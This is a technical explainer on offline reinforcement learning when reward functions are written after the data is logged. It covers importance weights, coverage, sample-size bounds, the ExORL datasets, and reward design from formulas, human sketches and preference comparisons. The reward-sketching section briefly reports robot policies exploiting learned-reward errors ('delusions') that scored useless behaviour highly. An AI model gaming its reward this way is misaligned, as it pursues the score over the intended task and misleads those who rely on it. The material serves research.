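# Learning from logged interactions when the reward functions are defined after collection

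## Why a reward can be defined after the data is collected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that scores each step, and a rule called a reward function computes it. In the textbook version, the agent learns by repeatedly acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a log, a fixed record of past interactions, and cannot collect more.

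A log has to contain what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next, but it does not need to include rewards. An analyst can write a reward function months after the last interaction and apply it to the stored record, then do the same with a different one. How far this works depends on which parts of the decision problem involve the reward.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of a problem with many decisions in a row is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition, which has six parts:

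- a set of states, where a state is a description of the current situation;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a distribution d₀ over starting states;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a patient with a chronic illness, the state might be the current symptoms and the drugs tried so far, and the action might be the next prescription. The patient's biology then determines the transition rule, which nobody fully knows.

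A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards it collects, with the discount applied. The Q-function is finer-grained: Q(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

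The E stands for an average over the states s′ that might come next. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state. For example, if an action gives no immediate reward but always leads to a state whose best action has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9, then the action has a value of 9. Q-learning, the family of algorithms that most offline methods build on, starts from arbitrary Q-values and repeatedly moves the left side of the equation towards the right side, using recorded steps of the form (s, a, r, s′).

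### The reward as a function of the record

Those recorded steps contain an r, and somebody has to put it there. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, show how, using clinical trials that assign each patient a random treatment at every stage. A trial with two stages yields, for each patient, a sequence like this:

o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃

Each patient's data form a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on, where o₁ is the set of baseline measurements, a₁ is the first treatment, and o₂ is the set of measurements taken after it. The sequence contains no states or rewards, so the analyst must define two functions before training a reinforcement learning algorithm on it. The state function summarizes the patient's history up to that point, and the reward function turns the state, the treatment and the next measurements into one number. Applying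 both gives the sequence the algorithm needs, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, and so on.

An analyst can use data to help choose the state function, by checking which summaries of the history predict well, but data cannot settle the reward function. The reward function defines what is worth optimising, and Lizotte and colleagues point out that this depends on the decision maker's aims. A patient's record typically holds one measure of symptoms and another of side effects. A reward based on symptoms favours aggressive drugs, while one based on side effects favours milder, less effective drugs. Doctors, patients and families weigh the two differently, and the analyst does not know their preferences when running the analysis.

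The choice of state function depends partly on the choice of reward, because a good state function must predict future rewards as well as future states. A state designed for one reward can therefore omit information needed for another. For example, if an analyst reduces each patient's record to a symptom score and later wants to reward stable weight, the states will no longer contain the patient's weight. Keeping the raw observations alongside the derived states avoids this problem.

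What survives a change of reward is easiest to see in the formula for the probability of a whole recorded sequence, which Levine and colleagues write as a product:

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The probability of a logged sequence of states and actions depends on the starting state, the transition probabilities and the logging policy π, which is the rule (human or machine) that chose the actions, but not on the reward function. Two analysts with opposite ideas of a good outcome can therefore use the same sequences and the same estimates of the transition and action probabilities. The value of every policy, the Q-function and which policy is best do depend on the reward, so the analyst has to recompute them when it changes. Lizotte and colleagues formalize this as a family of decision processes that share states, actions and transitions and differ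 only in a parameter δ inside the reward. The Bellman equation has the same form, with δ as an extra argument of r and Q, and its average over next states uses the same transition probabilities for every δ.

The transitions are separate from the reward only if the people in the log weren't responding to it. If they could see the score, or if their pay depended on it, the transitions partly reflect that old reward. A milder and far more common problem is that engineers built the logging policy to do well on an earlier reward. This doesn't change the transitions, but it determines which actions appear often in the log.

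The idea is about thirty years old. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. It estimates the number of steps from every situation to every goal, and one movement of the robot can update the estimates for all goals, whichever one the robot was pursuing. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, reports that with changing goals this algorithm needed an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, applied the idea to neural networks. They stored each episode again under a goal that the agent had happened to reach, and recomputed the rewards to match. In their toy problem, an agent flips one bit at a time to turn one string of n bits into another, and gets no sign of progress until the strings match.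 Without relabelling it succeeded only up to n = 13, and with relabelling up to n = 50. Those agents kept collecting data as they learned. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, presented a method for fixed logs from clinical trials. It computes the best policies for a range of trade-offs between two outcomes, and their 2012 paper extended it to more outcomes and applied it to schizophrenia treatment. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on several rewards that they had designed "post-hoc" for one batch of chat data. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) restates Kaelbling's premise that the goal has no effect on the transitions, but adds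 that an agent pursuing the new goal would often have acted differently, so a relabelled episode records the actions of a different policy.

### A log of 1,000 help conversations

An invented example makes the rest concrete. A company runs a help assistant that makes one decision per conversation: answer the user's question at once, or ask a clarifying question first. In every conversation it chose at random, answering with probability 0.8 and asking with probability 0.2, and it stored that probability. After 1,000 conversations the log looks like this:

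| Action | Logged probability | Conversations | Solved | Later messages (average) | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.8 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 2.0 | 40 (5%) |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.2 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 5.0 | 6 (3%) |

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes the single-decision case as a Markov decision process without transition dynamics. A context arrives (the user and the question), the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the episode ends. The value of a policy is its average reward. Because there is no next state, the Bellman equation has no next-state term, and the Q-value of each action, averaged over users, is the average reward in that action's row. Using the row average this way relies on actions being chosen at random, which keeps hard questions from being concentrated under one action.

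The company has three candidate rewards: whether the user's problem was solved, the number of later messages, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. The same 1,000 conversations lead to different recommendations under the first and third. If the reward is "solved", the assistant should always ask a clarifying question, which has a value of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the logging policy. If the reward is "thumbs-up", it should always answer at once, which has a value of 0.05, compared with 0.046. This second result rests on a thin margin, since four more thumbs-up among the 200 clarifying conversations would have made the rates for asking and answering equal.

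The log does not even determine whether "later messages" should count as good or bad. If the company treats them as a sign of engagement, asking scores better than answering, by 5.0 to 2.0. If it treats them as a burden on the user, answering scores better by the same numbers. Jaques and colleagues rewarded their chatbots for longer conversations. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models on a fixed set of simulated conversations, describes a reward that penalizes length when the agent itself decides how many questions to ask. The reward is the quality of the final answer multiplied by γⁿ, where n is the number of steps and γ is below 1. The paper calls this penalty critical because each reply from the user makes a correct answer more likely, so without it the agent could keep asking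 forever. With γ at 0.9, a perfect answer after five steps scores 0.59, and an answer of quality 0.8 after one step scores 0.72. The reward also applies to the whole conversation and need not split into a score per message, which suits outcomes like "solved" that are known only at the end.

A reward defined after collection can use only logged data. If a company did not record whether users came back the next day with the same problem, it cannot later reward lasting solutions.

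### Why a log is harder to learn from than trial

Nobody knows what would have happened if the assistant had asked a clarifying question in the 800 conversations where it answered at once. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes this as the general condition of such data, in which the log contains the reward for the chosen action but not for any other. With two possible actions in each of 1,000 conversations, there are 2,000 possible outcomes, and the company has recorded half of them. A new reward function can rescore the recorded outcomes but cannot fill in the missing ones.

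In the help log, randomisation largely repairs this, since the 200 clarifying conversations can represent the 800, with suitable importance weights (ratios of action probabilities) when a new policy mixes the two actions. How well this works depends heavily on which actions the logging policy preferred. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items and estimated the value of a policy that picks evenly among the ten best. One log came from a policy that favoured the ten items with the highest estimated reward, and the other from uniform random choice. A thousand observations from the favouring policy gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the uniform one, because a thousand uniform draws land on the ten relevant items only about once. But the first log was efficient for the reward its designers had in mind. If someone later defined a reward under which different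 items scored best, that log would contain very little data about those items.

Sequences of decisions make the problem worse, because a policy that acts differently also reaches different states. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an easier case, in which every state in the log is labeled with the best action. A policy learns to copy these actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best general bound on its number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows with Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is one. The first is larger because one early mistake can take the policy into states absent from the log, where its error rate may be anything, and it may never return to familiar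 states.

Q-learning has a further problem, caused by the "max" in the Bellman equation. Estimates for rarely logged actions are noisy, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. An agent that learns by trial would take the overrated action, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. Jaques and colleagues explain that an agent confined to a log cannot do this, and drifts towards the actions about which it has the least information.

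In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) measured how much it matters that a learner can't try its own actions. They trained pairs of identical Q-learning networks on Atari video games. The active network played, while the passive network received the same batches of experience in the same order but never chose a move during training. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn properly from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different moves in more than three quarters of states on average. In roughly 12 of the games, the passive network badly overestimated some of its values. Giving it the active network's training targets eliminated the overestimates but left most of the performance gap, so overestimation was not the root cause. In a harsher test, they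 copied a trained network, froze the original, let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the problem to how neural networks extrapolate to actions that the data barely covers. Consistent with this, the passive network did relatively better when the active one made more random moves. They used standard networks without the safeguards that offline methods add, so the results show how large the problem is when nothing is done to correct it.

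All of this happened under a single reward. With several rewards, the difficulty varies, because each reward has its own best policy and each of those policies has to be evaluated from a different part of the log. In the help log, the company can use 800 conversations to evaluate "always answer" and 200 to evaluate "always ask". It has none for evaluating a policy of handing the user over to a human agent, whichever of the three rewards it picks, because the assistant never did that.

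## Checking what the log can support

Before writing any reward functions, an analyst should check four things about the log: which outcomes it contains, how probable each logged action was, what the choice of action depended on, and which actions are missing. Hospital records are a useful example because they tend to have problems with all four. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It treated each four-hour period of a patient's stay as one step. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 possible actions per step.

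### Four things to look up

For each outcome field, the analyst needs to know when staff filled it in and for whom. The sepsis records have a single value for whether a patient died within 90 days, recorded after as many as 20 treatment decisions. A reward based on that value can score a whole stay but helps little in judging any one dose. Blood pressure is recorded throughout the stay, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that keeping it at a target level may not be associated with survival. The analyst also has to interpret blank fields. In the help-assistant log, 954 of the 1,000 users gave no thumbs-up, and the analyst can't tell from the log which of them were dissatisfied and which never press the button.

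The help assistant stored the probability of each action when it chose. A quick check is to compare those probabilities with the counts, and here 0.8 and 0.2 match 800 and 200 conversations. Doctors don't write down probabilities, so anyone using hospital records has to estimate them. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) did this for sepsis patients from the same database. For each patient's state, Sun and Tang estimated the probabilities from what clinicians had done in the most similar states in the data. They also trained a neural network for this, but with its estimates so little of the data counted towards the evaluation that they reported only the nearest-neighbour results.

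The analyst next needs to find out why the logging policy chose its actions. A confounder is a factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so if the analysis leaves out how sick they were, treatment can look harmful even when it helps. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a log contains every confounder, so the analyst has to ask people who know how the decisions were made. The help assistant's log avoids confounding because the assistant chose at random. The analyst needs to repeat this check for each new reward, since a factor that has no effect on one outcome may affect another.

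Analysts can also lose a confounder that the log does contain if they summarize the record too crudely. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a treatment policy. They repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

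Missing actions are easier to find because the analyst can count how often each action occurs among similar states. When Gottesman and colleagues skipped this check to show what a standard algorithm would do, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated the untried option above the one with a poor record. Gottesman and colleagues advise considering only decisions that have enough data. The analyst's list of actions can also be incomplete. An algorithm that controlled only intubation recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because it could choose no other treatment for patients who needed more care. The overuse disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

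### Importance weights and effective sample size

Coverage is how well a log contains the states and actions that a target policy (the new rule for choosing actions) would visit. It depends on both the log and the policy, so the same log can cover one policy well and another badly. To put a number on it, start with the importance weight of a logged action:

w = π_target(a | s) / π_log(a | s)

If the target policy would take the action twice as often as the logging policy did, the weight is 2. If it would never take the action, the weight is 0. For a sequence of decisions, the weight of the whole episode is the product of the weights of its steps. The effective sample size is then:

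(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This is the number of equally weighted episodes that the weighted log is worth. When all the weights are equal, it is simply the number of episodes. When one weight is far larger than the rest, it is close to 1. For the help-assistant log it comes out as follows:

| Target policy | Weight of each of the 800 "answer" conversations | Weight of each of the 200 "ask" conversations | Effective sample size |
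|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 1.25 | 0 | 800 |
| Always ask first | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Do each half the time | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 |

For "always ask", the 200 weights of 5 add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 5,000, and 1,000² / 5,000 is 200.

The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so one calculation per policy works for every candidate reward. Precision still differs between rewards. With 200 conversations, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the 70% solved rate and about 1.2 points for the 3% thumbs-up rate, which makes the thumbs-up estimate much less precise relative to its size.

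The effective sample size shrinks very quickly as sequences get longer. If the assistant made five such decisions per conversation, it would choose a clarifying question all five times in only one conversation in 3,125, and a log of 1,000 would probably contain none. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in the sepsis records. Of the 3,855 patients they used to test their learned policy, on average only 25 had a weight above zero, meaning that the doctors had made the recommended choice at every step. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above usually gives a smaller number and never a larger one. Even for a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action, the count was only 167.

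The 25 patients who remain are also unusual. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer chances for a mismatch. In one comparison, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched it, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

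Estimating the probabilities adds another error, which also multiplies across steps. If an analyst overestimates the probability of the doctors' choice by 10% at each of 13 steps, the weight of the whole stay is too small by a factor of about 3.5.

Sun and Tang measured how much the number of decisions matters by dividing the same hospital stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. Their test set had about 2,750 stays. For the policies they selected using the nearest-neighbour probabilities, the effective sample size was 26 to 50 with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps. They calculated these sizes after capping the largest weights and mixing a 10% share of the clinicians' estimated behaviour into each policy so that no weight would be exactly zero.

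They also found that the policies with the highest estimated values tended to have the least data behind them. Among the candidates, estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 where the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy. They picked the cutoffs by hand and note that no standard rule exists. (A later section covers the estimators that turn these weights into a policy's value.)

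### How much data several rewards need

An effective sample size describes one known policy. An analyst with several rewards doesn't yet know which policies they will lead to, and needs a log large enough to find a good policy for each. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many episodes this takes. Their method estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each pair of state and action. It then uses these estimates to compute the best policy for each reward.

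For a list of K rewards, the number of episodes scales as:

H² · log K / (d_m · ε²)

For every possible reward, it scales as:

H² · S / (d_m · ε²)

The symbols mean:

- H is the number of steps in an episode;
- S is the number of states, and A (used below) is the number of actions;
- K is the number of rewards on the list;
- ε is how far below the best possible value a policy may fall, where the highest conceivable value is H;
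- d_m is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the log, averaged over the steps of an episode and ignoring pairs with probability zero.

Both formulas leave out constants and part of the logarithm. The full log term for K rewards is log(HSA/δ) + log K, where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, so a single reward still needs data even though log 1 is zero. When the guarantee covers all possible rewards, the term is S · log(HSA/δ).

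Suppose an episode has 20 steps, with 1,000 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05. Then log(HSA/δ) is the natural logarithm of 2 million, or about 14.5. Going from 1 reward function to 20 adds log 20, or about 3.0, which raises the requirement by about 21%. Going to a million reward functions would nearly double it. Covering every possible reward function multiplies it by about 1,000, ignoring constants.

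This gap exists because a guarantee for a fixed reward requires only certain averages to be accurate, while a guarantee for all rewards requires the whole estimated transition table to be accurate. Suppose an action leads to any of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the log contains 1,000 instances of it. If a reward written in advance assigns 1 to half of those states and 0 to the rest, its true average is 0.5, and the estimate from the log has a standard error of only about 0.016. The estimates for individual states are much worse. By chance, about 37% of the states never appear in the log, and about 26% appear at least twice. A reward that assigns 1 only to the states that appeared at least twice would have an estimated average of about 0.63, but a true average of about 0.26.

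A guarantee for every possible reward has to cover the one that makes the errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up rather than cancel. Yin and Wang show that the worst-case error is at least half the sum of the absolute errors in a row of the transition table. With S states and n visits to a state-action pair, that sum shrinks in proportion to √(S/n), while the error in a single average shrinks in proportion to √(1/n), so the sum needs S times as many visits to become as small. They make this argument for evaluating every policy under one reward, but it works the same way when the reward varies.

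The example also shows why the formula applies only to rewards that the analyst lists before looking at the results. A later section covers rewards chosen afterwards.

In practice, d_m often matters more than K. With 1,000 states and 5 actions there are 5,000 pairs, so if all of them occur, d_m is at most 1 in 5,000. If the logging policy almost never tried some action in some rare state, d_m could easily be a hundred times smaller, and the formulas would require a hundred times as many episodes.

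The bounds hold only if the number of states is finite, the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and the rewards are known functions with values between 0 and 1. The log must also have a positive chance of containing every state-action pair that some policy could reach. A log of free-text conversations doesn't meet these conditions, since almost no two conversations pass through the same state. For such a log, the formulas are a guide to how the requirement grows, but they can't be used to calculate it.

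Many real sets of rewards fall between a short list and every possible function. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known objectives, where the user may choose any weights after the data is collected. The factor S then drops to d, provided d is smaller than S. With three objectives, the requirement is about 3 times that of a single reward instead of 1,000 times. The proof assumes an agent that explores to collect the data, so the result doesn't directly apply to a log that someone else made for another purpose.

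The coverage requirement can also be weaker. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the log's coverage only against what the best policy would do, so gaps elsewhere do no harm. But with several rewards, the log has to cover the best policy for each. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) states this as the requirement for data collected before the rewards are known.

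### ExORL: data gathered without a reward

In 2022, most logs for testing offline methods came from agents pursuing one task, and researchers tested the methods on that same task. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) instead collected data without a task. Their procedure, ExORL, had three stages: collect, relabel and learn.

The researchers used simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a robot arm called Jaco. They collected data with nine methods. One chose actions at random, and the other eight pushed the agent to explore, for example by seeking out states it predicted badly or by learning a set of distinct skills. Each dataset normally had a million steps. The researchers then computed a task reward for every step and trained five algorithms on the labeled data. One imitated the logged actions, and three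 were offline methods with safeguards against unfamiliar actions. The fifth, TD3, was a standard algorithm for agents that learn by trial and error, and had no such safeguards.

TD3 usually did best. Trained on a single walker dataset, relabelled for each of three tasks, it nearly solved standing and walking and made good progress on running. Ostrovski and colleagues had seen networks without safeguards fail on logs from an agent pursuing one reward. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has to extrapolate less when the data is diverse.

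They also compared exploratory data with data from a TD3 agent that had trained to make the walker stand. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, exploratory data gave scores 106% higher on average. The agent's data worked well for standing but did not transfer to the other tasks. When they mixed the two kinds, holding the total at a million steps, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. This gives a company that is still collecting data a reason to set aside a share of its traffic for varied actions, although results from a simulated walker may not hold for a help assistant.

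Exploration methods didn't always help. With the robot arm, random actions beat all eight of them, because they kept moving the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward. On the cheetah's running task, no dataset led to a policy close to the best possible. Larger datasets generally helped, but on the walker's running task the gains were levelling off by 10 million steps, and the score was still below the best possible.

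Researchers still use the ExORL datasets, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests a method on 16 tasks from them. Later studies have mostly confirmed that diversity matters, while showing how hard it is to obtain. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained a model that can produce a policy for any later reward, on data from three of the ExORL collection methods. With the full datasets, it averaged 389 out of 1,000 on data from the best exploration method and 111 on data from random actions. When they cut each dataset to 100,000 steps, the average over all three fell from 256 to 99.

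No collection method is best in every setting. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how large a region of states each dataset spanned. The exploration method that did best for Jeen and colleagues spanned the largest region with the walker but did poorly with a four-legged robot. Hu and colleagues also used a four-legged robot and found that when it tried randomly chosen behaviours, the data became less and less varied during training. Steering the robot towards behaviours it had rarely achieved gave better results.

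Random data can be enough for some problems. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that, for scheduling problems, coverage of states and actions mattered more than the quality of the logged solutions. The paper attributes this to two features of scheduling: the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly, and all solutions have the same length.

Real logs are likely to be smaller and more uniform than ExORL, because running a highly exploratory agent in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous (*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, 2025). The choice of algorithm can partly compensate. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues report that a fairly simple method that learns by predicting the next state still worked on low-coverage data where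 more complicated methods did poorly.

Jeen and colleagues deleted every leftward move from a log of a point moving through a maze. The remaining data still contained everything needed to reach two different goals. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a version that assigned low values to actions absent from the log reached both. But if the only route to a goal had required moving left, no method could have learned it from that log.

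## Writing candidate rewards and labelling the log

An analyst who knows which outcomes and actions a log contains can define rewards based on them. Some rewards are formulas that a computer can apply to the whole log in seconds. Others depend on judgement, so the analyst usually collects judgements on a small part of the log and trains a model to predict them for the rest.

### Formulas over logged fields

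The reward that takes the least work is a formula over fields already in the log. For the help assistant, one candidate gives 1 point for a solved problem and subtracts 0.02 for each later message. Under this reward, asking first has a value of 0.60 and answering at once has a value of 0.56. Raising the penalty to 0.04 changes these values to 0.50 and 0.52, so answering at once becomes the better choice. The arithmetic is exact, so any error comes from the choice of fields and weights.

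*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for both choices. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers reach something worth having for its own sake. In a driving task, for example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. The designer then picks a measurable quantity for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds, and draws a diagram of which quantities cause which. The reward can omit a quantity if it already accounts for all of that quantity's direct causes. An algorithm finds the least demanding set that accounts for everything the designer cares about. This step relies on the designer knowing the causes and would fail if one were unrecorded.

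Shi and Knox set the weights by asking people to compare made-up pairs of outcomes. For the help assistant, a question might be whether a problem solved after six messages is better than one left unsolved after two. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows as n · log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms in the reward, R is the size of the region of possible weights and ε is the acceptable error. With five terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 31 questions, ignoring constants. The method treats every answer as correct, so a single mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights.

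*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models for more of the process. In its method, EARS, one model plays the person who wants something done and another plays a facilitator. Their dialogue produces a few features, each written as a short Python function, and a guess at the range of each feature's total over an episode. EARS then draws random values from those ranges to create imagined episodes, collects preferences between pairs that differ in at most two features, and fits a weight to each feature. An analyst can run the resulting code on an existing log if the log contains the observations the code needs.

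The researchers tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known rewards for each. They ranked 500 simulated episodes by the known reward and by the learned one, and scored the agreement from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The simplest alternative is to have a language model write the reward function directly from a description of the goals. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, this direct method scored 0.27, while EARS scored 0.85 when a language model with the same description answered the comparisons. With a far more detailed description, produced from the known reward's code, the direct method scored 0.21. On a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, EARS scored about zero and the direct method scored 0.27.

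No people answered questions in these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly compare imagined episodes, some of which could never happen. An analyst with a log can reduce this problem by taking the feature ranges from real episodes.

### People scoring old episodes

For many goals, the log doesn't record how well the agent did. A robot's log holds camera images and joint positions, but no measure of how well it stacked two blocks. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people add this information through reward sketching. An annotator moves through the video of an old episode and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the robot is to completing the task at each moment. A band at the top of the scale means that the task is done. One person can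 label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. These were 2% to 3% of the episodes in each dataset, and a neural network trained on the sketches labelled the rest. Annotators largely agreed on which moments within an episode were better, but they used the scale differently, so the researchers trained the network mainly to rank frames within an episode. If a sketch placed one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, the network was trained to score it at least 0.1 higher. It was also trained to score successful frames above 0.9 and unsuccessful ones below 0.7.

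With familiar objects, the resulting policies lifted the green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. When the researchers kept the same rewards but trained each policy only on episodes recorded for its own task, both rates fell to 0%. So the sketches helped mainly by making data from other tasks usable.

Learned rewards typically err by giving high scores to useless behaviour. Cabi and colleagues call these errors "delusions" and found that early policies often exploited them. To correct them, they ran the policy on the robot, sketched some of the episodes where the error appeared and retrained, usually two or three times per task. Someone with only a log can't do this. They can watch the logged episodes that the network scores highest, but that will only expose errors about behaviour the log contains. Progress is also hard to sketch for walking, which repeats the same cycle, and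 for tasks where speed matters.

A task may not need a label on every frame. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of label on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. One kind marked every frame of 16 to 47 successful episodes as solved or not. The other only identified 181 to 371 episodes as successful, without showing when the success occurred. To estimate the timing, the method first assumed a reward of 0 until a fixed moment in each successful episode and 1 afterwards. It then split the data in two, trained a network on each half and used each network to relabel the other half, repeating this several times. With enough successful episodes, this matched the frame-by-frame labels. But the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they had none of the mistakes people make.

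### People comparing episodes

People often find it easier to choose the better of two clips than to give either one a score. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of predicted rewards over clip A. If the sums for the two clips are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

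The predictions depend only on the difference between the sums, so part of the reward is undetermined. When the clips are the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step changes no prediction. But if an analyst applies the reward to conversations of different lengths, the extra 0.1 per step favours the longer ones.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took the clips from an existing log, so they didn't have to run the system to produce them. Their method, OPRL, trains several reward networks from different random starting points and selects for labelling the pair of clips on which the networks disagree most. If a fraction p of the networks scores the first clip higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the networks split evenly. In a small maze, the researchers started with five random pairs and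 added five chosen this way. The resulting policy reached 93.5% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 78.2% when they chose all the pairs at random. In a simulation of merging traffic, choosing pairs at random worked better.

In those tests, the answers came from the true reward. Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people taught a simulated robot to circle a maze counter-clockwise, even though the log contained no complete circle. The policy completed the circle by combining parts of other journeys.

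As a control, they replaced every reward in 17 standard test tasks with zero or with the average reward, then trained policies as usual. Performance dropped enough on only five tasks to make them useful for testing rewards. Many offline algorithms stay close to the logged actions, so if those actions were good, the policy will be good whatever the reward. Good performance is therefore weak evidence for a learned reward unless the analyst has also trained a policy on a constant reward for comparison.

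Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement about rewards is the wrong guide, because many disputed steps have no bearing on which policy is best. OPRIDE also trains several reward networks, but then estimates the long-term value of states under each and looks for pairs of clips where those values conflict. For value estimates Vᵢ and Vⱼ, it picks the pair that maximises:

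| (Vᵢ(A) − Vⱼ(A)) − (Vᵢ(B) − Vⱼ(B)) |

OPRIDE also discounts future rewards more heavily where the value estimates vary most, which limits the effect of overestimated rewards. With ten comparisons per task on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, compared with 30.4 for OPRL.

Yang and colleagues also ran the zero-reward control, which makes their results look less impressive. On a task of pushing an object, zero rewards scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1, so the ten comparisons added almost nothing. On a sweeping task they helped a lot, with OPRIDE scoring 78.5 and zero rewards 29.0. OPRL, also using ten comparisons, scored only 10.6 on pushing and 6.8 on sweeping, so a poorly learned reward can produce a much worse policy than zero rewards.

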